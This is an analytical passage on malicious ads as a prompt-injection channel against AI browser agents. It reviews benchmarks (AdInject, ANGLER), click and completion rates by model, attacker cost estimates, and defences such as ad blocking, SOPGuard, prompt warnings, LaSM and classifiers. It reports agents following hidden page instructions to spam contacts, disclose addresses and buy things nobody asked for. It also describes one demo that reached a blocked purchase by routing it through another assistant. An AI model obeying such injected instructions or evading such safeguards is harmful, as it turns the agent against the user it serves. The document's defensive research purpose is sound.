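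Wang and colleagues also tested R-MCTS, an agent that explores several possible sequences of actions before choosing one. They report that, with GPT-4o, 76.13% of the sequences it explored included the ad. Because this is a share of explored sequences, it isn't comparable with the other click rates.

### Size and format

The size and format of the ad also made a large difference. These results are for GPT-4o with Set-of-Marks on VisualWebArena.

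| Ad | Click rate | Average steps before the click |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up, 4% of the screen | 37.96% | 8.54 |
| Pop-up, 8% | 93.99% | 1.75 |
| Pop-up, 12% | 94.44% | 1.20 |
| Sidebar, standard size | 81.01% | 3.75 |
| Banner, standard size | 77.32% | 2.67 |

The banner result is the most useful to a real advertiser, who can buy banner space much more easily than a pop-up. GPT-4o clicked the banner in more than three quarters of runs, so an ad that claims to be blocking the page can work even when it isn't a pop-up.

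The 81.01% result for sidebar ads probably overstates how well they work, because it includes some pop-ups, which Wang and colleagues used when a site had no sidebar.

The number of steps matters because the test ad, unlike a real one, stayed available until the agent clicked it. An agent that took more than eight steps to click the small pop-up had often had several chances to click it, so the rate per impression would be lower than 37.96%. Agents clicked the larger pop-ups almost immediately, so the rates per run and per impression should be close for those.

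### After the click in AdInject

AdInject's test had no landing page, so a click could not lead to any of the harms that Wang and colleagues warn about, such as leaked information or installed malware.

The agents stayed on the same page after clicking, which explains why they often finished the user's task. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree and a screenshot completed 45.83% of tasks with the ad present and 44.90% without it. With Set-of-Marks, its completion rate fell from 25.93% without the ad to 18.51% with it. Claude 3.7 with the accessibility tree and a screenshot completed 45.38% of tasks with the malicious ad and 33.33% without it, a difference that more likely reflects variation between runs than a benefit from the ad.

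These task results are a poor guide to a real attack, in which a click would take the agent to another site. The agent might follow instructions there, go back to the original page or lose track of what it was doing.

However, an agent can harm its user and still finish the task, so a completed task is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. In StakeBench, Wang, Li and colleagues planted instructions in reviews and product information. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs but left the user's task largely intact. Someone who asked for a pair of boots could receive them without noticing that the agent had also disclosed an address.

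### Checking what actually changed

REEF, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues published with ANGLER in October 2026, records whether harm occurred. Its nine sites simulate Coursera, Facebook, GitHub, Headspace, JD, Skyscanner, Slack, Walmart and YouTube. Each of the eight models went through 100 attacked runs per site, for a total of 7,200.

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to post a message on the simulated Slack. Before the run, the software resets the site and confirms that the message isn't there. When the agent stops, the software checks for the message again, and the run counts as completed only if it finds it. The software ignores the agent's account of what it did, and no AI model judges the result. Separate checks record whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it caused the harm but later undid it.

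This method gives much better evidence of harm than a click does, but its completion rate understates harms that can't be undone. If an agent posts the message and then deletes it, the attack doesn't count as a success, even though someone could have read the message in the meantime.

The completion rate also gives every goal the same weight, although a criminal would value an unauthorised purchase much more than a visit to the wrong page. Of the 326 goals in the benchmark, 108 involve browsing and only require the agent to reach a particular page. Another 70 involve publishing content, 55 involve transactions, 51 change account settings and 42 are minor actions.

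About a third of the goals also need at least ten actions, including nearly all of those on the Walmart and Skyscanner sites. These two sites had the lowest average completion rates across all attack types and models, at about 13%. Headspace was almost as low, at 14%, even though its goals are mostly shorter, so length is probably only part of the explanation. An attacker who designs a landing page can ask for something much shorter, such as filling in one form.

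### Clicks and completed goals with ads

Huang and colleagues' results for ads show that agents with similar click rates can differ greatly in how often they complete the attacker's goal.

| Model | Click rate | Completion rate | Completions per 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 29.3% | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 8.3% | 14 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.9% | 38.1% | 68 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.3% | 6.6% | 12 |
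| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.8% | 14.1% | 41 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.0% | 1.7% | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0 |
| All models | 34.6% | 13.9% | 40 |

The last column divides the completion rate by the click rate. It is an upper estimate of how often a click leads to harm, because an agent can sometimes reach the attacker's goal without clicking the link. For example, when Huang and colleagues placed instructions in ordinary page content, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the goal in 2.2% of runs but never clicked the link.

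GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked almost equally often, but GPT-4o completed the attacker's goal more than three times as often. Wang and colleagues assume that the click is the hardest step. This fits GPT-4o and GLM-5V-Turbo reasonably well in these tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to complete the attacker's goal after about six in seven of its clicks.

The results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are the strongest evidence against premise 5. Both models rarely clicked the ads, and neither completed the attacker's goal. Claude's click rate fell from 58.0% for Sonnet 4.5 (2025) to 1.8% for Sonnet 5.5 (2026).

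GLM-5V-Turbo is also from 2026 but had the highest completion rate of all, so a model's age is not a reliable guide to how well protected it is. An attacker whose ad fails on the best-protected products may still reach agents that run on other models.

The 0.0% result also doesn't prove that the ads never work. Each of the two best-protected models had 900 runs, and based on the models' overall completion rates, roughly 500 to 650 of those involved an attack placed in the page. If the four types of placement came up equally often, about 150 runs per model had ads. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing in all 150.

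Less persuasive ads are probably not the only reason for ANGLER's lower click rates compared with AdInject's, because the two models also rarely clicked ANGLER's pop-ups, whose message is closer to AdInject's. GPT-6.1 Sol clicked the pop-ups in 5.4% of runs and completed the attacker's goal in 0.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did each in 2.3% of runs, which suggests that even rare clicks can lead to harm.

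The same models were much easier to mislead when the attacker's instructions appeared in the user's request. GPT-6.1 Sol completed the attacker's goal in 32.5% of these runs. Huang and colleagues give two figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 39.8% in one place and 32.9% in another. An advertiser cannot edit a user's request, but these results show that the models' resistance to ads does not extend to every kind of attack.

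### Comparing the two experiments

AdInject and ANGLER both tested GPT-4o with the accessibility tree and a screenshot as input. The model clicked AdInject's pop-up in 93.51% of runs, ANGLER's pop-ups in 83.3% and ANGLER's ads in 56.3%. Because the model was nominally the same, the differences probably come mainly from the ads, the sites and the agents' software. Comparing AdInject's results for old models with ANGLER's for new ones would therefore exaggerate the improvement. The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.5 is more reliable because ANGLER tested both under the same conditions.

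ANGLER's figures are hard to apply to an actual ad campaign. Its promotional wording probably attracted fewer clicks than AdInject's notice, but its attacker had more information than an advertiser gets.

Keeping agents on one site could have raised or lowered the completion rate. An advertiser can build a landing page around a single harmful action, so the agent doesn't have to navigate a shop's menus. But to misuse the user's account at the shop, the agent would have to go back or open the shop in another tab, and ANGLER's agents could not switch tabs.

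The ten actions available to ANGLER's agents also did not include asking the user for approval. Commercial agents that ask before making a purchase or sending a message should complete an attacker's goals of this kind less often, provided the user reads the request and refuses.

Failed attacks also disrupt users' tasks. Across all types of attack, including those in the user's request, agents completed 44.4% of tasks with ANGLER present and 61.9% without it. AdInject's test may have missed most of this disruption because its ad disappeared after the click.

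### Ordinary ads that fit the task

Unlike AdInject's coffee ad, which no agent clicked, ordinary ads that fit the agent's task have attracted many clicks in tests.

For *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a hotel booking site with a banner for one hotel and a sponsored listing for another. They gave each agent ten requests, most of them for a romantic holiday, and repeated each request ten times. In 100 runs each, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both clicked the banner 59 times, OpenAI's Operator 47 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 29 times.

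Most of these clicks led to a booking. GPT-4o booked the hotel after 56 of its 59 banner clicks, Claude after 51 of 59 and Gemini after all 29. The bookings were not harmful, because the users had asked for a hotel and the advertised one existed on the site. But they suggest that an agent sent to buy something may follow a relevant ad through to payment. A fake shop could exploit this without showing the agent a false warning or giving it any instructions.

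When the user asked for a cheap holiday, the agents chose the cheapest hotel in 90% to 100% of cases, even though the ads promoted other hotels. An advertiser therefore has much less influence when the user's request already determines the choice.

The way a platform builds an ad also affects the click rate. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested agents on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's site, where one of the tasks was to buy a subscription. No agent clicked the side banners when they were linked images, even with a button drawn into the image. When the researchers added a real button element over the image, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each clicked a banner in 7 of 10 runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 5. Operator, which works from screenshots, clicked none.

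AdInject's ad had a real button, so its click rates may overstate how often agents click image ads. The newspaper test, however, makes attacks look harder than they are, because its agents could ignore the banners and use the subscription link at the top of the page. An agent has no such alternative when it believes an ad is blocking the only way to continue.

Nitu and colleagues also found a case in which an ordinary promotion led agents to spend money. They gave agents invented card details and asked them to find and enter competitions. The site advertised a discount on subscriptions with a chance to win a trip. GPT-4o and Claude bought a subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini in seven. In other tasks, the agents needed an article that required a subscription, but they used free articles or headlines instead.

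Whether these purchases were harmful is debatable. The user had asked to enter competitions and had supplied a card, but had not mentioned spending money. The agents treated the purchase as part of the task, which resembles the mistake AdInject is designed to cause.

### What a hostile page can obtain

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated what happens when a hostile page reaches an agent with access to a user's real accounts, which experiments on simulated sites cannot show. Zenity mainly used OpenAI's Atlas browser.

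In one demonstration, researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the linked page contained hidden instructions for the agent. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was already signed in, and sent every contact a message asking them to sign up too, so one misled agent could expose many more people to the same page. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because the agent used the account as its owner would.

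SecurityWeek reports that in another demonstration, Atlas put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safety measures stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. However, they didn't stop it when the researchers had it ask Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did so.

Neither demonstration used an ad. The hostile page could serve as an ad's landing page, but the user had sent Atlas to it, so signing up there was part of the task. An agent that arrived after trying to close an ad would have less reason to trust the page. Zenity showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they work. For the WhatsApp attack, the researchers had to get past several of OpenAI's filters, which many small advertisers could not do.

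Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI says it deployed an update that year to address the problem and that its newer ChatGPT app has the same protections, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*. SecurityWeek, however, says there is no easy fix, because the attack relies on agents reading one site and acting on another, which they need to be able to do. Atlas has since closed, but Zenity found more than 20 security problems in AI browsers and extensions from five companies and considered Atlas the best protected.

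Criminals have started to write pages with similar aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. An attacker could use an ad to bring agents to such a page.

### The cost of a click and of a completed goal

To estimate the cost of an attack, divide the cost of one agent impression, *k*, by the rate at which agents respond. If *a* is the agents' click rate and *c* is the completion rate, then

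cost per agent click = *k* / *a*

cost per completed goal = *k* / *c*

The table uses the earlier example of $0.40 per agent impression. That price depends on assumptions about ad prices and agent traffic, so the differences between rows are more informative than the exact amounts.

| Experiment and model | Cost per agent click | Cost per completed goal |
|---|---|---|
| AdInject, GPT-4o | $0.43 | Not measured |
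| AdInject, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $0.60 | Not measured |
| ANGLER, GPT-4o | $0.71 | $1.37 |
| ANGLER, GLM-5V-Turbo | $0.72 | $1.05 |
| ANGLER, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.69 | $4.82 |
| ANGLER, all models | $1.16 | $2.88 |
| ANGLER, GPT-6.1 Sol | $10.26 | No completions |
| ANGLER, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $22.22 | No completions |

The AdInject rows cover agents that received both the accessibility tree and a screenshot. All the amounts are based on one impression per run, so they are too low wherever an agent needed to see the ad on several pages before it clicked.

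The attack could be profitable at a few dollars per completed goal if the goal is a purchase or payment. But an advertiser can't choose which models load the ad. Suppose one agent in five responds like GPT-4o in ANGLER's tests and the others never complete the goal. The average completion rate is then 0.2 × 29.3%, or about 5.9%, and each completed goal costs $6.83. If only one agent in twenty is vulnerable, the cost rises to about $27.

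If every agent were as resistant as the best two models, the attacker's cost per completed goal would depend on a completion rate that nobody has measured precisely. At 2%, the highest rate comfortably consistent with the estimated number of runs, that cost would be $20, and at 0.1% it would be $400. An attacker could still recover $20 from some purchases, but hardly any ordinary fraud would bring in $400.

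Setup costs could matter more than the price of impressions. Suppose an attacker spends $500 on a landing page and an account that passes verification. Buying 1,000 agent impressions brings the total to $900 and, at the 13.9% average, produces 139 completed goals at about $6.50 each. If the platform suspends the account after 100 agent impressions, the attacker has spent $540 on about 14 completed goals, or $39 each. A platform can make the attack much less profitable by suspending the account quickly, even if it misses the ad before it runs.

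Some harms make up for the attacker's ad spending in other ways. For example, an agent that messages all its user's contacts spreads the attack at no further advertising cost, although most recipients won't have an agent open the message.

### Paying by the click

Many advertisers pay for each click instead of each impression. An attacker who does this pays nothing when people ignore the ad, but still pays when people click it, and there are far more people than agents.

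Let *p* be the price of a click, *s* the agents' share of impressions and *h* the click rate of people. Then

cost per agent click = *p* × (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*) / (*s* × *a*)

Suppose again that agents account for 0.5% of 200,000 impressions and that one in a thousand people clicks, which gives 199 human clicks. If 94% of agents click, they add 940 clicks. At $0.50 a click, the attacker pays $569.50, or $0.61 per agent click. If only 4% of agents click, they add 40 clicks, and the attacker pays $119.50, or $2.99 per agent click.

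An ad that costs the attacker only $2.99 per agent click would usually lose the auction. The platform would earn $119.50 from space that could bring in $400 at a CPM of $2, and platforms often take the expected number of clicks into account when they choose a winner. To match $400, the attacker would have to pay about $1.67 for each of the 239 clicks. That raises the cost per agent click to $10, the same as paying for impressions at the same click rate. Paying by the click saves money only if competition for the space is weak or the platform expects more clicks than the ad gets.

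Refunds matter more here than they do for impressions. If the platform recognised all the agents' clicks as invalid and charged only for the human ones, the attacker would pay $99.50 in either case. With a 94% click rate, the cost per agent click would fall from $0.61 to $0.11, so refunds meant to protect honest advertisers would cover most of the attack's cost. But cancelling the charges for 940 of an ad's 1,139 clicks would give the platform a good reason to look at the ad again.

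## Defences at the platform, the browser and the agent

Defenders don't have to make an attack through ads impossible, only too expensive. If a defence stops a share *d* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, then

cost per completed goal = *k* / (*c* × (1 − *d*))

At $0.40 per agent impression and ANGLER's average completion rate, a completed goal costs the attacker $2.88. A defence that stops half of these attacks raises the cost to only $5.76, which many frauds could still recover, while one that stops 99% raises it to $288.

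### Testing ads on agents before approval

Ad review is mainly designed to catch ads that deceive people. A platform could also test each ad on agents by placing it on private pages, sending several agents there with ordinary tasks, and counting the clicks. The tasks should be unrelated to the ad, such as finding a soup recipe when the ad is for a hotel, so that the agents have no good reason to click it.

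This test would easily have caught AdInject's ad, which GPT-4o clicked in most runs. If an ad persuades 60% of agents, ten runs will almost certainly include a click. But if it persuades only 2%, ten runs have an 82% chance of including none. The platform should therefore also test with some older models that are easier to mislead.

Google already runs a similar test in reverse. According to Parker, its automated systems generate malicious sites to attack Chrome's agent, prioritising attacks that could reach many users, including those delivered through ads. Google could run real ads through the same systems, although Parker doesn't mention any plan to do so.

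The test would miss a fake shop whose ad looks like any other shop's. It would also take longer than the current automated review, which takes seconds for some ads. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a full run took between one and five minutes on average, depending on the model. A platform could reduce the total time by ending each run after a few steps and testing only ads from new accounts.

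### Withholding ads from agents

A platform could also leave an ad slot empty when the visitor is an agent. It would lose little money, because it already has to cancel charges for much of the automated traffic it detects. But the platform first has to recognise the agent, and many agents look like ordinary Chrome users.

Developers could solve this problem by making their agents identify themselves to every site. However, a site that can recognise an agent can also block it, as some of HUMAN's customers already do. Developers who do this therefore risk making their agents less useful than a competitor's.

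The browser could instead identify the agent only in requests to ad companies, so that publishers' servers wouldn't receive the label. But a browser that can recognise those requests can simply block them.

### Blocking ads in the browser

Ad blockers use filter lists, which volunteers and companies maintain. Two rules for the recipe site might look like this:

```
||adplatform.example^
recipes.example##.sponsored
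```

The top rule cancels every request to the ad platform's domain, so the ad never arrives. The bottom rule hides any element labelled "sponsored" in the recipe site's code.

Ad blockers protect agents better by cancelling the request for an ad than by hiding the ad. A hidden element disappears from screenshots but stays in the page's HTML. In early 2026, University of Washington researchers tested agents on pages with hidden elements. Atlas and Anthropic's Chrome extension read the hidden elements, while Comet and Gemini in Chrome did not. Some agents could therefore still read an ad that a blocker only hides.

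Ad blocking works best on display ads from outside companies and worst on ads from a site's own domain, such as sponsored listings, sponsored search results and native ads. A marketplace sends its sponsored listings in the same response as its ordinary ones, so the browser can't cancel the request without losing the whole page. The blocker has to find and hide each ad instead, and the site can prevent this by changing the labels in its code.

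Brave blocks most third-party ads by default, while Chrome generally lets ads load unless a site persistently uses especially intrusive formats. An agent working inside the user's browser usually benefits from any ad blocker the user has installed, but an agent running on a developer's servers has only the protection the developer provides.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested an ad blocker. An agent can't read or click an ad that never loads, so the main uncertainty is how many ads the blocker's filter list misses.

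### Hiding ad frames from the model

In Google's design for Chrome, the sites an agent can use depend on what its task requires, so the design doesn't need a list of ad companies. Parker describes two sets of origins for each task. An origin is roughly a site's domain, plus its connection type and port number. The agent can only read content from origins in one set, but can also click and type on those in the other. A separate component chooses the origins without access to untrusted web content, so text on a page can't directly influence the choice.

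If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't show the frame's content to the model. Google's example is a page where a person sees banner ads but the agent doesn't. An agent looking for lentil soup would not receive the boot ad.

The version that Google had built by December 2025 was simpler and tracked only the origins on which the agent was allowed to act. Parker doesn't explain how it treated frames from other origins. In the University of Washington tests one to two months later, Gemini in Chrome read cross-origin iframes, as did Comet, Anthropic's extension and Atlas in agent mode. This shows that Chrome did not hide every frame from another site. The tests don't establish whether ad frames reach Google's agent, because the researchers used ordinary embedded pages, which Chrome may have considered relevant to the request.

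Brave's Leo, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode and Atlas without agent mode did not read frames, even those from the same site. This keeps out any ad in a frame, but also embedded payment forms and maps. That loss is easier to accept in products that mainly summarise pages than in an agent that has to complete a purchase.

Choosing frames by relevance avoids that drawback but only works if relevance is judged well. The University of Washington researchers say it is unclear how Google determines relevance or how well its method withstands manipulation. An ad for a fraudulent hotel could seem relevant to someone booking a hotel. Hiding frames also does not hide ads that a site builds into its own page, which is how Wang and colleagues inserted their test ad.

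If an agent works from screenshots, the browser has to cover the ad in the image as well as leave out its text. If the covered ad is still on the page, an agent that clicks by coordinates could click it by accident.

### Limiting where the agent goes and what it takes along

Clicking an ad normally takes an agent to another domain, so the browser can still intervene. In Google's design, a model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered page, so an attacker can't easily give it instructions directly. A variant of the same model checks any new origin before the agent goes there.

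The check on new origins is probably more useful against AdInject than the check on actions. Agents often have to close a box that covers the page, and the critic has no access to the page to verify that the box covers anything. But an unknown advertiser's site has no obvious connection with a soup recipe, which is a good reason to refuse the visit. There is less reason to refuse when the user is shopping and the ad leads to a fake shop. Parker gives no figures for how often either check works.

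Other protections apply after the agent has reached a page. Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps scripts from different sites apart, to AI agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a version called SOPGuard, described in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). It labels each piece of data with the origin where the agent read it, and keeps the label when the model summarises or rewrites the data. If the agent then tries to enter the data on a page from another origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user.

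The researchers tested SOPGuard on their own benchmark, in which agents handle private information on one page and then visit another, which often contains malicious instructions. SOPGuard reduced unauthorised transfers to zero. It increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79% and did not significantly reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

SOPGuard could stop an ad's landing page from obtaining an address that the agent had read in the user's mailbox, although it doesn't prevent the agent from clicking the ad. It probably wouldn't stop the agent from entering card details that the user had typed into the request, because those didn't come from another page. It would also interrupt many legitimate tasks. For example, copying the soup's ingredients from the recipe site into an email moves data between origins, so the user would have to approve it.

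### Warnings in the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested only one kind of defence, a warning added to GPT-4o's prompt. They placed it either beside the user's goal or in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The agents received the accessibility tree and a screenshot.

| Warning | Click rate, warning beside the goal | Click rate, warning in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
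| None | 93.51% | 93.51% |
| Ignore irrelevant content | 93.51% | 93.99% |
| Ignore ads and do not interact with them | 92.60% | 92.60% |
| The same, and do not click the ad's close button | 56.94% | 89.35% |

The general warnings made almost no difference. A warning about irrelevant content is poorly suited to an ad written to seem relevant to the task. More surprisingly, agents told not to interact with ads still clicked one that was plainly labelled as an ad. They may have thought that closing the ad did not count as interacting with it.

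A warning placed beside the goal that named the exact button prevented about 79 clicks in 216 runs, but GPT-4o still clicked in 123 of them. The same warning was much less effective in the system prompt, perhaps because the model paid more attention to text next to the task.

Even the best result has little practical value, because the developer would have to know the button's wording in advance and the attacker could change it. Still, warnings take little effort to add and had no consistent effect on how many tasks the agents completed, so developers lose little by including them. Newer models may also follow warnings better than GPT-4o did, but Wang and colleagues' results give no reason to rely on warnings.

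### Strengthening parts of the model

Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, tried to make models resist pop-ups without retraining them or relying on a warning. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from elsewhere in the input, and a small neural network called an MLP processes the result. The layer adds both outputs to its current representation of the input, *X*. LaSM makes these outputs slightly stronger in some of the layers:

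*X′* = *X* + α × Attention(Norm(*X*))

*X*_next = *X′* + α × MLP(Norm(*X′*))

Norm brings the values to a standard scale, and setting α to 1 leaves the model unchanged. To choose which layers to scale, the researchers started with all of them, narrowed the range from each end, and kept the range that gave the most correct answers. For Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 28 layers, they chose layers 7 to 18 and an α of 1.1. This increased the model's attention to the icon that closes the pop-up.

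LaSM was tested with 12 styles of pop-up on 200 screenshots. A defence succeeded if the model chose to close the pop-up. The average success rate rose from 18.9% to 66.4% for pop-ups unrelated to the user's request, and from 14.8% to 68.3% for related ones. In a test with complete tasks on Android phones, LaSM raised the share of tasks that a related model completed from 18.75% to 30.36%. The paper's introduction claims a success rate above 95% for every style, but its results for Qwen2-VL-7B reach that level only when a prompt also tells the model to close the page if nothing on it is useful.

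LaSM might make AdInject more effective. Success for LaSM means closing the pop-up, but AdInject's ad gets clicks by offering a fake way to close it. A model that focuses more on close buttons could find the attacker's button sooner. Yan and colleagues did not test this.

The same measure makes the results for prompt warnings hard to interpret. A warning to ignore pop-ups raised the success rate for unrelated pop-ups from 18.9% to 39.5% with Qwen2-VL-7B, but lowered it from 68.6% to 28.7% with LLaVA, another open model. Some of that drop may have come from LLaVA following the warning, since clicking the page behind the pop-up counted as a failure.

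LaSM also needs careful tuning. In one test, Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded 94.79% of the time with α at 1.10 but only 16.11% at 1.30. LaSM requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that builds an agent on another company's closed model can't use it.

### Training against injection

Training probably explains most of the low click rates of late-2026 models. Huang and colleagues ran every model in the same research software, without the protections that commercial browsers add. The resistance of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 must therefore come mainly from the models themselves or from the services that run them.

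OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the agent. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, meaning it tries many attacks and adjusts according to which succeed. According to ITPro, OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on these attacks, giving priority to those that currently work.

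eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply but instead sent the user's boss a resignation letter. After the update, the agent noticed the attack and warned the user.

A single example doesn't show how much the training helped. OpenAI declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Google also trains Gemini on known attacks and measures how often attacks on Chrome's agent succeed, but Parker doesn't give the results. Huang and colleagues' figures are more useful here because they come from outside the companies and cover ads specifically.

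Yan and colleagues found that models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, closed pop-ups less often than the original models. The researchers suspect that the training pushed the models more strongly towards completing the task, which made them more likely to follow a pop-up that seemed related to it.

Training covers every page the agent visits and doesn't require identifying which parts are ads. But an attacker can subscribe to the finished product and keep trying new wording. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI thinks such attacks may never be fully solved.

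### Classifiers

A classifier is a model that looks for malicious content but does not have to carry out the agent's task. Google's classifier runs alongside the main model and checks every page the agent sees. If it flags content as a deliberate attempt to turn the agent against the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that content.

AdInject's ad would be hard to classify because much of its wording could appear in a legitimate notice. A classifier that searches for commands to ignore earlier instructions would miss it, while one that flags every request to close a box would constantly interrupt the agent.

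False alarms are a problem even with obvious injections. When Google searched the web for injections, most of its initial matches were harmless text, such as articles explaining prompt injection. Google needed a language model and then human reviewers to sort them, but an agent in the middle of a task can't wait for a human reviewer.

False alarms are a bigger problem because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one page in 120,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged one clean page in 1,000 would produce about 120 false alarms for every injected page, even if it caught them all. Someone whose agents open 2,000 pages a day would get only two false alarms a day, but would soon learn to expect alarms to be false.

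A platform could use a classifier more easily when reviewing ads than a browser can during a task. Ads are short, few have a legitimate reason to give instructions to an AI system, and a human can check uncertain cases before the ad runs.

### Asking the user

If the other defences fail, the agent can still ask the user before it does something harmful. Chrome's agent must get the user's approval before it visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and nothing on a page can change that list. Before purchases and messages, the agent will "try to pause", in Parker's words. This is a weaker safeguard because software first has to recognise that the action is sensitive.

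The agent also must not be able to give the approval itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text planted on web pages led browser agents to approve access that the user had not mentioned in the task.

Asking users to approve an agent's actions works best when the harmful action looks wrong. A user who asked for soup ingredients will probably refuse a request to message every contact, but one who asked for boots may approve a purchase from a fake shop, especially if the request shows the boots and the price but not the name of the site. Frequent requests also encourage people to approve without reading and remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

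Developers can limit the harm without asking users so many questions. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode that kept users involved on sensitive sites. A logged-out agent can't send messages from the user's WhatsApp account, whatever instructions a landing page contains. It also can't do legitimate tasks that need an account, such as emailing the recipe to a friend, but many tasks, such as comparing prices, don't require a login.

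### Removing ads altogether

A browser could remove every ad it recognises whenever an agent is in control. This is the simplest way to close the channel, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An attacker could still buy space on a trusted site, but the message wouldn't reach the agent if the browser recognised the ad.

Publishers would currently lose little by not showing ads to agents. A site that sells a million impressions a month at a $2 CPM earns $2,000. If agents account for 0.5% of those impressions, removing ads for them costs the site $10, or less if the platform already refuses to pay for automated traffic. If agents accounted for 20%, the loss would be $400. Publishers will therefore object more strongly as people send agents to sites they used to visit themselves.

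Publishers could respond to ad blocking by shutting agents out or charging them for access. They could also replace display ads with sponsored articles and listings served from their own domains, which are much harder for browsers to remove. That would leave agents with the ads that most resemble ordinary content, so blocking display ads could eventually make the remaining ads more dangerous.

Users might lose something too, because an ad can contain a genuine discount or come from a small shop that may have no other way to appear on the page. Users who want something specific lose less. An agent looking for a hotel, as in Stöckl and Nitu's experiment, can find one in the ordinary results. An agent that never sees ads also avoids offers that appear only because someone paid for them.

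The strongest objection to removing ads is that attackers can also use reviews, comments or product descriptions, so developers would still need defences against those attacks.

This is a good reason to keep the other defences, but not to keep the ads, because an attacker who can't use ads has to find a way to post on each site separately. Removing display ads by default, except when the user asks for offers, would close most of this channel at little cost while agents remain a small share of visitors.

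### Who pays and who can act

The user usually suffers the harm but can do the least to prevent it. Someone who runs many tasks at once can't watch every page, and most people have no way to judge how well an agent resists injection. Users can install an ad blocker, keep the agent logged out of their accounts and read the approval requests.

Publishers can ban pop-ups and require ads to run in frames, which makes the ads easier for browsers to exclude. But a publisher that accepts fewer kinds of ad may earn less, while most of the benefit goes to other companies' users.

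Ad platforms can stop a malicious ad on every site at once, but they have mixed incentives. A malicious ad earns them money until they remove it, and testing every new ad on agents would add costs and delay honest advertisers. Platforms also depend on public trust, which gives them more reason to act once such attacks are common than before anyone has documented one.

Agent developers are in the best position to prevent these attacks. They can hide ads, limit where the agent goes and train the model to resist malicious instructions, all without waiting for anyone else. They also have an incentive to act, because a widely reported theft could drive customers away. However, each restriction makes the agent slower or less capable, and customers are more likely to notice an unfinished task than a prevented attack.

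Developers have responded unevenly to outside warnings. Trail of Bits reports that the companies whose agents it had attacked declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on when to publish a flaw. The University of Washington researchers sent reports to every company whose product they had tested. They say Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully, while OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic had not replied by April 2026. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the security boundaries of Chrome's agent.

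Google has more options than most of these companies because it sells ads and makes both a browser and an agent. It can test ads on its own agent, suspend advertisers whose ads mislead the agent, and hide ad frames from the agent in Chrome. Hiding them costs Google little as long as it treats automated impressions as invalid. If advertisers begin to pay for ads shown to agents, Google will have a financial reason to show its agent the ads that its security design is now meant to hide.
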